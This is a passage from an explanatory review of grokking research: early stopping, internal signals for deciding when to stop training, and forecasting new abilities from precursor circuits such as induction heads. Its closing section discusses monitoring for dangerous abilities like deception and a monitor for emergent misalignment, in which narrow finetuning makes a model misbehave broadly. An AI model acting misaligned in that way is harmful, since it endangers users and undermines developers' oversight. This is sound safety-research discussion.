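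The direction of the weights therefore carries information about the eventual circuit before test accuracy jumps. That doesn't mean the circuit has already formed, because the random starting weights may favour some frequencies. Changing the weights' length moved the time of the jump only about 30% of the way towards the other network's.

Even direct interventions can have side effects. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), the researchers found that grokking came later when they mixed the representations of different examples during training. They acknowledged that the mixing might also have altered the gradients or Adam's step sizes, and replaced "causal" with "interventional" throughout the paper. They knew of no proposed explanation of grokking that had passed a fully causal test, which would also have to control for these side effects.

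## When to stop training

Most people who train a network have no circuit to measure, so they decide when to stop by looking at its scores on held-out data. The usual stopping rule based on those scores would end many runs during the plateau.

### Early stopping

In ordinary overfitting, the validation loss falls while the network learns general patterns, then rises as it fits the quirks of individual training examples. Early stopping ends training once the validation loss has gone a set number of epochs, called the patience, without improving, and keeps the weights from the epoch where that loss was lowest. This saves computing time. It also limits overfitting, because weights usually start small and grow during training, so a shorter run keeps them smaller.

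Early stopping is based on the assumption that a network that has stopped improving on validation data won't start again, which is false when a network groks. It can also end training too early for weight decay, which may need thousands of steps to take effect.

In the main run by Nanda and colleagues, test loss was high during memorisation, which ended at epoch 1,400, and then flat until epoch 9,400. With the test pairs as validation data, a rule that stops training when test loss has gone 1,000 epochs without falling at least 1% below its previous best would have ended this run by epoch 2,400, if "flat" means no improvement of that size. That is about 7,600 epochs before the jump at around epoch 10,000, and only 1,000 epochs into the 8,000 in which the circuit was forming.

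The rule might also return nearly untrained weights. A network that has memorised its training pairs can assign high probability to wrong answers on the test pairs, which can give it a higher test loss than a network that assigns equal probability to every answer.

### Why a longer patience doesn't solve the problem

A patience of 10,000 epochs would have been long enough for that run, but it would have stopped all twenty S5 runs by Jeong and colleagues before their test accuracy jumped. Those networks had all memorised the training data by step 390, but their jumps came between steps 27,600 and 160,500, with a median of 64,050. A patience of 64,000 steps would therefore still have stopped about half of them too early. Even a patience long enough for the slowest of the twenty would have about a 1 in 21 chance of being too short for another run of the same kind.

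These runs differed only in their random seed. Changing the split between training and test pairs moved the median jump of ten runs between about step 73,000 and step 85,000. Training settings matter far more, so a patience chosen for one set-up is a poor guide for another. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong and colleagues trained transformers on addition modulo 97. The jump came on average at step 840 with a learning rate of 0.002, but at about step 100,000 with a learning rate of 0.0001.

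A limit on training steps can also mislead researchers. In the same study, the jump in test accuracy took 2,100 steps at a weight decay of 1 and 12,700 at 0.1. Another sixfold increase would put the jump at about step 76,000 for a weight decay of 0.01. No network generalised at that setting within the 15,000-step limit, and the paper classes it as too weak for grokking.

### What a long plateau implies about continuing

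Whether to keep training depends on what the network is doing. If the wait were memoryless, the network would have the same probability q of generalising at each step, however long it had already trained. The expected net benefit of one more step would then always be q times the value of a network that generalises, minus the value of the compute it uses. If q were 1/10,000 and a network that generalises were worth more than the compute for 10,000 steps, continuing would be as worthwhile at step 500,000 as at step 500.

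In practice, nobody knows whether a given network can generalise. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that it can, and that a network that can generalise has the same chance of starting to do so at each step, with an average wait of 10,000 steps. After 10,000 steps without success, the chance that the network can generalise has fallen to 27%, and after 30,000 steps to 5%. Under these assumptions, a long plateau is a reason to stop training.

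A gradual build-up can reverse that advice, because the earlier steps have already built part of the circuit. In the twenty S5 runs, no network's test accuracy had jumped by step 27,000, but the median remaining wait had fallen from about 64,000 steps to about 37,000. If the waits had been memoryless with the same median, about five of the twenty networks would have jumped by then, and the others would still have had a median of 64,000 steps to go. Stopping at step 27,000 would therefore have lost progress. But this calculation relies on twenty finished runs of the same task. Someone training a network on a new task has only the flat test accuracy curve, and would need some other measurement to tell whether a circuit is forming.

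### Could training stop before cleanup?

If the circuit exists before test accuracy jumps, it might be possible to stop training early and remove the memorised answers by hand. This kind of removal can work on a fully trained network. When Nanda and colleagues replaced such a network's scores with a fitted sum of cosines at the five key frequencies, test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

Extracting the circuit during the plateau requires knowing three things. The first is the circuit's form. For modular addition, a researcher would have to know that the useful part of the output consists of waves in a + b, and someone who knew this could write down the rule without a network. The second is which frequencies this network uses. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five from 56, although a researcher with some labelled validation pairs could test the frequencies one at a time and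 keep those that help. The third is whether the circuit is good enough yet. Restricted loss was still falling during cleanup, so a circuit extracted early would be a rougher version of the final one.

The saving would also be modest. Extracting the circuit at epoch 9,400, when cleanup began, would save 4,600 of the 14,000 epochs, or about a third. Extracting it earlier would save more, but the circuit would be less developed.

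Fitting a new readout to the network's hidden features, as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan did, requires less prior knowledge, although for transformers they also had to filter the features by frequency.

### Signals proposed as stopping rules

Several studies from 2026 propose internal signals, computed during training, and use them to decide when to stop. But if a signal appears before test accuracy jumps, the network still fails on new inputs at that point, and stopping then would leave it that way. Once the network has generalised, validation accuracy is enough to show it. An early signal is more useful as a reason to continue training or, if it doesn't appear, as a reason to give up.

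**Weight norm.** Truong and colleagues derived a rule from their delay law that fits this second use. They measure the squared weight norm at memorisation, then fit an exponential curve to the norm over the next 100 steps to estimate how fast it is shrinking and where it should settle. They use these three values to predict the delay, and the rule is to stop training if the model has not generalised within 1.5 times that long. On 60 seeds of a single set-up, 57 predictions were too long, but all 60 were within a factor of two of the actual delay.

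The fit relies on a small change, since at the measured rate the excess norm shrinks by only about 13% in 100 steps. The rule also calls for stopping or raising weight decay if the norm at memorisation is no more than twice its predicted final level, on the assumption that the run won't generalise. The paper's results cast doubt on that advice. At a weight decay of 2, the two norms were almost equal, yet three of the ten networks eventually generalised, after about 44,000 steps on average. At a weight decay of 5, none did.

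**Separation between classes.** Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, proposed the inter/intra-class distance ratio. It uses the representations of held-out inputs just before the readout and groups them by correct answer:

ILDR = (average squared distance between group centres) / (average squared distance of inputs from their own group's centre)

A high ILDR means that inputs with different answers are far apart compared with the spread among inputs with the same answer. The signal fires when ILDR exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight networks learning multiplication modulo 97, it fired between 500 and 1,300 steps before test accuracy passed 95%, with an average lead of 950 steps. In single runs, the lead was 2,900 steps on division and 14,800 on S5.

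Golwala then tested ILDR as a stopping rule on five seeds, ending every run 200 steps after the signal.

| Signal fires | Training stops | Accuracy would pass 95% | Accuracy at the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,800 | 35.2% |
| 4,000 | 4,200 | 5,200 | 31.6% |
| 4,400 | 4,600 | 5,100 | 36.5% |
| 3,900 | 4,100 | 5,900 | 7.1% |
| 3,500 | 3,700 | 3,700 | 99.3% |

The reported average saving of 18.6% is measured from the signal, and it falls to about 14% when the grace period is included. The only network that worked when training stopped had passed 95% accuracy at that same step, so the rule saved nothing in that case. Golwala acknowledged that the signal does not predict how much longer a network needs.

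Calculating ILDR every 100 steps, as in these experiments, added 41% overhead to training, more than the rule saved. Calculating it every 500 steps cuts the overhead to about 8%, but can delay the signal by almost half its average lead.

The signal gave no advance warning in runs with 40% or 50% of the pairs. Golwala attributes this to the representations and the answers improving together when data is plentiful. A simpler reason may be that the signal uses step 3,000 as its baseline, so it cannot fire before then, and those networks passed 95% accuracy at steps 3,000 and 3,100.

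**Spectral entropy.** The mixing experiment mentioned in the previous section comes from work by Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as an Empirical Signature of Delayed Generalisation in Grokking*. Their signal measures how evenly a network's representations spread over the d available dimensions. If pₖ is the share of the variance along the k-th principal direction, then

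H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log d

H is 1 when the variance is spread evenly and 0 when it all lies in one direction. In transformers with 128 dimensions learning addition modulo 97, H fell from about 0.78 to 0.609 on average, which is equivalent to going from variance spread evenly over 44 dimensions to variance spread evenly over 19.

The researchers' threshold of 0.609 is the average value of H at the jump to generalisation, and individual networks ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. They report that networks cross this threshold before they generalise, 1,020 steps ahead on average, but that lead comes from a different event, the first time H drops by more than 0.05 within five checks. In a follow-up with five seeds, three networks reached 99% test accuracy with H still above 0.609.

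Their forecast of the number of steps remaining is

245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

which gives about 13,300 steps at H = 0.78, 4,700 at 0.70 and 1,300 at 0.65. The formula explains about 54% of the variation, and the researchers put its 95% margin at roughly 6,000 steps either way. They also report an average error of 4.1%, but this is for forecasts made at the last step before the jump and is a percentage of the whole run. With an average jump at step 14,360, 4.1% is nearly 600 steps, when the right answer was one.

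To test whether the fall in H matters, the researchers mixed 10% of another example's representation into each example's own during training. This delayed the jump from step 14,360 to step 19,420 on average. When they also kept the weight norm on its usual course, the average rose to step 22,664, and two of 30 networks did not generalise within 50,000 steps. According to the paper, mixing keeps H above the threshold. But all ten networks trained with mixing alone generalised, so either mixing only slowed the fall in H or a network can generalise without crossing the threshold.

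A low H does not guarantee generalisation. In a simpler network without attention, trained on arithmetic modulo 41, H fell from 0.76 to 0.15 while test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. The network's representations had become concentrated, but they had almost no correlation with the waves that the task requires.

According to the paper, stopping within 1,000 steps of crossing the threshold could save 86% of the training budget, but it doesn't state the budget. It reports an average crossing at step 13,340, so training would stop by about step 14,340. That saves 71% of the 50,000-step limit on the runs. Saving 86% would require a planned run of about 100,000 steps. An appendix gives a saving of only 7%, measured against the step at which the networks generalised. The 86% figure equals 12,370 divided by 14,360, the average warning time of the forecast divided by the average time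 of the jump. If that is its source, it describes stopping at about step 2,000, when the networks could not yet do the task.

### Is the circuit worth waiting for?

Even if we could predict exactly when test accuracy will jump, we would still need to know whether the result justifies the computing time. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines this for questions that combine two facts. To answer "When was Barack's wife born?", for example, a network has to find that his wife is Michelle and then find her date of birth. The researchers invented 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities and trained a transformer that applies the same weights repeatedly, so that it can look up a second fact the way it looked up the first. They trained it on every fact individually but left 2,000 of the facts out of the combined training questions, then tested whether it could combine those.

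The network fitted its training data by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps, the intermediate entity (Michelle, in the example) began to appear in the network's middle layers on test questions. Final answers became reliable only after about a million steps. As in modular addition, part of the mechanism worked long before test accuracy rose.

However, the network was already using the same two-stage path on combinations of ordinary facts before it generalised to the reserved ones. He and colleagues concluded that during the long wait the network connects the reserved facts to this existing path, rather than learning a new way of reasoning. When they added training questions that paired each reserved fact with an ordinary one, in both positions, the network reached the same solution within 300,000 steps. None of the added questions was a test question.

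They next taught the trained networks 2,000 new facts. If the new fact came first in a question and an old one second, a network with the mature circuit could answer almost immediately. If the new fact came second, the network found the intermediate entity but not the answer. The network that had been trained quickly, using extra questions, did equally well, so the longer training gave no advantage in learning new facts.

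Another network was trained with extra questions only for reserved facts in second position. Its accuracy curve looked like grokking, but its correct answers did not pass through a recognisable intermediate entity, and it could not combine new facts with old ones. The researchers called this "fake grokking". Their method detects the entity only in a form that the output layer can read, so the network may have represented it differently. However, its failure on new facts is independent evidence that something was missing.

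This is a good argument against waiting when the extra questions are available, but without them the network needed the long run to handle the reserved facts. The study also covers only one unusual architecture and invented data.

### More data, a different norm or stopping

More data is the better choice where examples are easy to get. In single runs on arithmetic modulo 97, Golwala's networks passed 95% accuracy at step 15,800 when trained on 20% of the pairs, at step 3,800 with 30% and at step 3,000 with 40%. Going from 20% to 30% added about 940 examples and saved 12,000 steps, while the next 940 saved only 800. If the training set is smaller than the critical size, below which weight decay favours memorisation, more data may be the only remedy.

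When the data are fixed, adjusting weight decay can require less compute than training for longer. Xu and colleagues showed that suitable training settings can remove the grokking delay in linear models. Truong and colleagues' experiments show that changing weight decay can make a large difference for a transformer, but can also go wrong.

| Weight decay | Networks that generalised | Average step of the jump |
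|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – |

At step 5,000, a run with a weight decay of 0.1 would have about 7,700 steps left on average, while starting again with a weight decay of 1 would take about 2,100. A few short runs that include weight decays both above and below the current one are therefore a better use of computing time than one very long run. Holding the weight norm slightly below its usual value at the jump also shortened the delay in the experiments described earlier, but the best value has to be found for each type of network.

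Stopping makes sense when there is direct evidence that more training can't help, such as when rounding errors have reduced the loss on almost every training example to exactly zero. It also makes sense when the ability isn't worth the cost of the runs needed to find out whether it will appear. A flat validation curve is weak evidence of either. The internal signals are not yet much better grounds for stopping, because their developers tested them mostly on networks that went on to generalise.

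## Forecasting a new ability from a circuit that forms first

An internal signal that is too unreliable for deciding when to stop training might still be useful for predicting that a model is about to acquire a new ability. A useful warning needs enough lead time to act on and a low false-alarm rate, meaning that it seldom occurs in runs where the ability never appears. The forecasts also need to be calibrated. When they give a range of training steps with 90% confidence, the ability should appear within that range about 90% of the time.

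A long lead is not enough to make a signal a useful forecast, as the synchronisation signal showed. Correctly ranking the runs by when they gain the ability is not enough either, because an alarm that responds to the ability itself would rank them perfectly without giving any warning.

### Early signals in grokking networks

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, tried to predict from the first 400 training steps whether a network would generalise. They trained transformers on modular addition with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and measured how strongly the training loss oscillated. The settings with strong early oscillations roughly matched those with high validation accuracy at step 10,000. In one run, the network memorised before step 300 and generalised at about step 7,000, so a reliable signal at step 400 would have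 come about 6,600 steps before generalisation.

However, Notsawo and colleagues compared the two patterns without setting a threshold, so their signal has no defined false-alarm rate. High learning rates could also strengthen the oscillations without making the network generalise. And the signal was meant to predict whether a network would generalise, not when.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* uses a signal called the commutator defect, which measures how much the order of two training steps matters. Starting from the same weights, the network takes a step on batch A and then one on batch B. It then goes back and takes the steps in the opposite order. If the gradients didn't change from place to place, both orders would lead to the same weights. The defect is

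‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖)

where θ_AB and θ_BA are the weights after each order, g_A and g_B are the gradients and η is the step size. The signal fires when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value.

One task was SCAN, which requires translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Another was to say how deeply nested each bracket in a sequence is. The signal came before the jump in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked and in at least 14 of the 15 bracket runs, with leads of 200 to 112,000 steps. For SCAN, the paper fits

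lead = 0.149 × (step of the jump)^1.18

This formula can't forecast the jump, because it requires the step at which the jump happens. The signal alone predicts that step poorly. In two SCAN runs with the same learning rate, it appeared at step 1,500 in both, but one network grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. A signal fixed at step 1,000 in all 11 SCAN runs would give almost the same formula, with an exponent of 1.21 and an equally close fit.

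The false-alarm rate is also unknown. The paper reports no false positives among six networks trained without weight decay, but this means only that none of them grokked, which doesn't show that the signal was absent. In earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, the defect grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that did not grok.

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) reported both lead times and false alarms in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. They recorded the log-probability that a network gave to the correct answer on 100 fixed training examples, and summarised these values by 19 points of their distribution. They fitted a simple linear model to how the distribution changed over a short window of training. A large residual (the linear model's error) suggests that the network's behaviour is changing in a new way.

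The table gives the results for 17 new networks learning modular addition, with thresholds set as multiples of each run's own baseline.

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual above 5× baseline once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| Above 10× in two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| Above 20× once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not reported |

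The middle rule, which Wang and colleagues chose, raised ten alarms, and grokking followed only four of them. Its median lead has a 95% interval of 142 to 2,426 steps. On another set of random seeds, the same rule raised almost no alarms and detected none of the networks that grokked.

They also report a score of 0.93 for distinguishing the two kinds of run, meaning that a randomly chosen grokking run has a 93% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen run that doesn't grok. This figure summarises all possible thresholds, so it can be high even when an alarm set at one particular threshold is wrong more often than right.

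### Scoring forecasts on 466 grokking runs

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) sets out rules for testing such signals. A forecaster may use only the training record so far and may raise only one alarm per run. The ability counts as present once performance crosses a fixed threshold, and an alarm after that point has no lead time. Researchers must choose the alarm's settings on one set of runs and test them on another. Each set must include at least five runs in which the ability never appears, and the forecaster may raise false alarms in at most 5% of such runs.

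Howe first applied these rules to 466 existing grokking runs, in which transformers learned modular arithmetic or networks learned to classify handwritten digits. The runs included interventions from his work on representational structure, which changed the time of the jump in test accuracy by a factor of up to about 100.

On the digits, a forecaster that combined several internal measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay. Howe then fitted the forecasters to ordinary runs only and tested them on runs with interventions. The forecaster that had been best at avoiding false alarms failed, because it relied partly on the weight norm to avoid them and the interventions had broken the usual link between the norm and generalisation.

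A simpler probe of the network's representation still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning, but was more prone to false alarms. Howe improved it by accepting its alarms only when the norm was in a range where earlier experiments had shown that networks can generalise. The combination gave 12,400 steps of warning and missed no runs. It still worked when the training recipe changed because the range was based on knowledge of the mechanism rather than fitted to ordinary runs.

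On the algorithmic tasks, no forecaster stayed within the 5% limit. Some networks that had built the right structure but could not generalise showed more apparent progress on internal measurements than networks that were about to succeed. This is a serious problem for forecasting from circuits, because the evidence for a growing circuit is strongest in modular arithmetic. The success on digits is harder to attribute to a circuit, since Chou and colleagues found that the representation deteriorated during the plateau in a similar set-up.

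Another probe, which needed no labels, seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. When Howe tested it on new runs, it raised false alarms, and he found that it had mostly been detecting his interventions.

### Induction heads and the head that comes before them

Howe had more success with induction heads in language models. These heads form abruptly, and their formation depends on a simpler part forming first. This isn't grokking, because the model does not first fit a fixed training set and generalise only later.

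An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later the name "Ada" again, and that each word is one token. As Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain, the model can predict "Lovelace" in two steps:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Lovelace" now contains the information that "Ada" came before it.
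2. At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer looks for a position that "Ada" came before. It finds "Lovelace" and raises that word's score as the next token.

The same circuit works on random sequences of tokens, so it follows a rule and does not depend on memorised phrases. A one-layer model can't form it, because the second step uses the output of the first.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when the models also gain most of their ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced this ability, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. The researchers noted that harmful behaviour might also appear abruptly.

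The timing depends strongly on the training settings. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of updates before induction heads emerge is roughly

574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates. Predicted and observed times, measured in training tokens, had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference.

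This formula gives a forecast before training starts. But it gives the same forecast for every run with the same settings, so it can't predict which of two such runs will develop the ability first.

### Thirty runs with the same settings

To forecast individual runs, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed. They learned an artificial language in which the next token depended on the current one and some passages repeated. He counted induction as present when, at two checks in a row, repetition made the correct token at least about seven times as probable. The runs reached this point between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

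The alarm went off when a head in the first layer gave an average of at least 10% of its attention to the previous token. The order of the alarms almost perfectly matched the order in which the ability emerged, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning came 975 steps before the ability emerged, which was about 15% of the time to emergence.

Training loss ranked the runs equally well (0.977), though Howe gave it an advantage by choosing its best threshold afterwards. But its median warning was only 50 steps, and in at least one run the warning came after the ability had appeared. The loss mostly reflected the change as it happened. Small early improvements in copying were almost unrelated to the timing (−0.03).

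To test for false alarms, he also trained 15 models that could not learn induction, and none triggered the alarm. Ten were trained on a version of the language without repeated passages, and five had only one layer.

He then turned the alarm into a forecast with a range. On 15 of the 30 runs, he measured how far the actual emergence time was from the alarm time plus 975 steps, and used these errors to set a range that should contain the actual time in 90% of future runs. The range was 300 steps wide and contained the actual time in all 15 other runs. Emergence times across all 30 runs spanned 1,750 steps, so the alarm narrowed the forecast considerably.

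### Blind tests

Howe fixed the complete rule in a public repository before training models with new settings. The rule predicted that the ability would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm.

| Change from the original runs | Forecasts that were right | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Wider model and less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New language with the same kind of structure | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

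These are good results, but 19 correct forecasts out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 75%.

The fixed delay of about 975 steps then failed when Howe changed how fast the models learned. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and ability 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to emergence. The median was 84.3%, and individual runs ranged from 73.9% to 89.8%. This suggests the rule

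time of emergence ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

He noticed the pattern only after seeing the data, so he tested it on new runs with another learning rate. He predicted that the ability would appear between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm time, and it did in all five runs.

The new rule works in more settings but is less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, it predicts that the ability will emerge between steps 6,105 and 7,480, compared with 6,325 to 6,625 under the old rule. The new range is almost as wide as the spread of emergence times in the original 30 runs, so the rule is most useful when the training settings are new and nobody knows even roughly when to expect the ability.

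Howe doesn't know why the fraction is about 84%. He hypothesises that different structures compete for the gradient, so other things the model can learn delay the circuit's formation and lengthen the gap in proportion.

### A language in which the precursor is misleading

The original language may have prevented false alarms. Without repeated passages, the next token depended only on the current one, so attending to the previous token didn't help a model predict it. In real text, attending to the previous token helps with prediction in many ways.

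Howe therefore designed a trap language in which the token before the current one also affects what comes next, so a previous-token head is useful whether or not induction can form. He correctly predicted that his rule would fail on this language. It gave a false alarm in each of ten runs where the models couldn't learn induction, between steps 650 and 4,400.

A second signal, based on small early improvements in copying, also gave brief false alarms in two of ten runs when Howe used it alone. He had decided in advance to test a combined alarm that required both signals at the same check. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where induction could form, it put the emergence times in the correct order and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

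The combined alarm works because each signal can rule out a different mistake. A previous-token head may exist for another purpose, and a small improvement in copying may be temporary. But the improvement in copying is a change in the model's behaviour, so the ability was partly visible from the outside, even though the model would still have failed a test with a high pass mark.

Across the programme, the appropriate alarm gave no false alarms in 33 runs where induction could not form. Even if those runs were a random sample of the cases a monitor would meet, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%. The runs came from only two kinds of artificial language, so the rate elsewhere could be higher. Without the trap language, the simple precursor would have looked perfectly reliable, which shows that measured reliability depends heavily on which blocked runs a researcher includes.

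### Public language models

Howe also tested whether the same order appears outside his own models. He examined saved checkpoints from three families of public language models: Pythia, from EleutherAI, and two generations of OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Model | Tokens seen | Previous-token score | Copying gain (threshold 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 |
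| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 |

In each case the previous-token head was already above the threshold of 0.10 while copying was not. At the next Pythia checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens, the copying gain had risen to 9.7. Copying passed the threshold by 12 billion tokens in OLMo and by 21 billion in OLMo-2. The warning in OLMo-2 may have lasted less than 20 billion tokens, because copying could have appeared at any point between the two checkpoints.

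All five sets of Pythia checkpoints changed at the same stage, as Aoyama and colleagues' formula would suggest for models with the same batch size and sequence length. Howe concluded that researchers cannot use public checkpoints to test forecasts for individual runs, because only one run is available for each set of training settings.

Other Pythia runs might make such a test possible. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines ten seeds at each of several model sizes. Models with different seeds learned a simple repetition task at different times, and some of the smaller ones never learned it. Those models would be well suited to measuring false alarms if the saved checkpoints are close enough together.

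Monitoring one particular head is also unreliable. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed induction in three models, each with about a billion total or active parameters. Induction appeared early in all of them, but the heads responsible changed substantially during the rest of training. The ability can also weaken. Howe found that the induction score in the smallest Pythia model had fallen from 0.93 to 0.36 by the time the model had trained on 67 billion tokens.

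### Delayed generalisation during pretraining

Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, usually involves little repetition and has no separate set of training questions for each ability. This makes it hard to tell when a model has memorised something without generalising.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) made the comparison for grammar in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. They used pairs of sentences such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert", where a model should give the correct sentence a higher probability. They searched the training text for the phrase that contains the grammatical difference, in either its correct or incorrect form, and counted pairs with a match as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar.

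They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps. In five grammatical categories, accuracy reached 80% on familiar pairs before it did on unfamiliar ones. For the 60-million-parameter model, the lag was 100 to 900 steps, depending on the category and the seed. Training loss fell smoothly and did not show when each rule began to generalise.

Random divisions of the pairs into groups of the same sizes did not reproduce the lag, but this doesn't rule out word frequency as an explanation. Phrases that occur in ordinary web text probably contain more common words, which could make those pairs easier even without memorisation. The researchers also chose the five categories from 67 partly because those five showed a measurable lag. A sixth category that met the other criteria showed none.

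During the same period, the model's representations of correct and incorrect sentences generally became easier to separate, and a few attention heads began to attend more strongly to the word that determines the right form. Muckatira and colleagues did not test whether these changes could forecast the improvement, so their study shows a delay in pretraining but not an early warning.

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) proposed measures that need no test set. The study used ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Each of its layers contains many small networks called experts, and a router chooses which ones process a given input. The sequence of chosen experts is the input's pathway.

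The researchers looked at training texts whose loss had become low and stable. After that point, the pathways of different texts became more similar, and the choices within each pathway became more consistent from layer to layer. The researchers interpret this as a move from handling each text separately to using shared knowledge. Benchmark scores in mathematics, coding and other subjects also rose after the loss on related training texts had levelled off.

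| Measure | Correlation with benchmark accuracy in four subjects |
|---|---|
| Difference between pathways | −0.93 to −0.98 |
| Consistency within a pathway | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.07 to 0.79 |

These correlations don't establish that the pathways give advance warning. Li and colleagues calculated them only for checkpoints after accuracy had begun its steady rise, so each correlation uses at most ten points from a single run. During that rise, almost anything that changes steadily will correlate with accuracy, including the number of training steps. The study also included no runs in which generalisation failed. The measures may help to track progress with little computation, but they haven't been tested as forecasts.

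The researchers briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it on the benchmarks. Muckatira and colleagues objected that this makes it unclear how much of the delayed improvement in scores came from pretraining.

### Monitoring for dangerous abilities

A developer who tested OLMo-2 for copying after a billion tokens would have found no sign of it, although the first part of the circuit had already formed. The same could happen with a dangerous ability. A failed test shows that a model lacks an ability at that checkpoint, but not how close the model is to gaining it.

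Looking inside the model helps only if the developer knows what to look for. Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, trained a probe to read answers from the hidden states of a small reasoning model before the model could give them itself. The probe was right 5.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for an untrained model, though always favouring the most common answers would have scored 4.8%. This is some evidence of hidden progress, but it doesn't identify the computation the model was learning.

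Researchers had already worked out the induction circuit and knew that it required a previous-token head. Howe acknowledged that most worrying abilities have no known precursor. His method can only test a precursor that someone has already proposed.

The second requirement is a set of runs in which the ability can't form. A developer usually trains a frontier model only once, so there is no failed run to compare it with. Howe recommends making such runs by removing the data the ability depends on or by changing the architecture. In some of them, the precursor should still be useful for another purpose, so that it can form without the ability. This is practical for small models and for an ability as well understood as copying. For an ability such as deception, it isn't clear which data to remove, or whether results from small models would apply to a large one.

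Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when a developer monitors many abilities. Suppose it monitors 100 abilities and five of them will appear. With a false-alarm rate of 9%, it should expect eight or nine false alarms and at most five correct ones. That might be acceptable if an alarm led only to closer testing, but not if it stopped training.

The warning might also be short. If the 84% rule held for a large model, the alarm would go off around day 50 for an ability that appeared on day 60. Ten days could be enough for further tests, but any change to the training recipe might require recalibration.

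A monitor for harmful behaviour has so far given less warning than this. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests a monitor for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly much more widely. The monitor uses the model's internal state to estimate how often it will misbehave, and raises an alarm when the estimate reaches 6%. In the 24 runs where misbehaviour reached that level, the alarm came earlier in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. It gave no false alarms in the 12 runs that stayed harmless. The monitor could therefore detect the problem reliably without behavioural tests, but rarely in advance.
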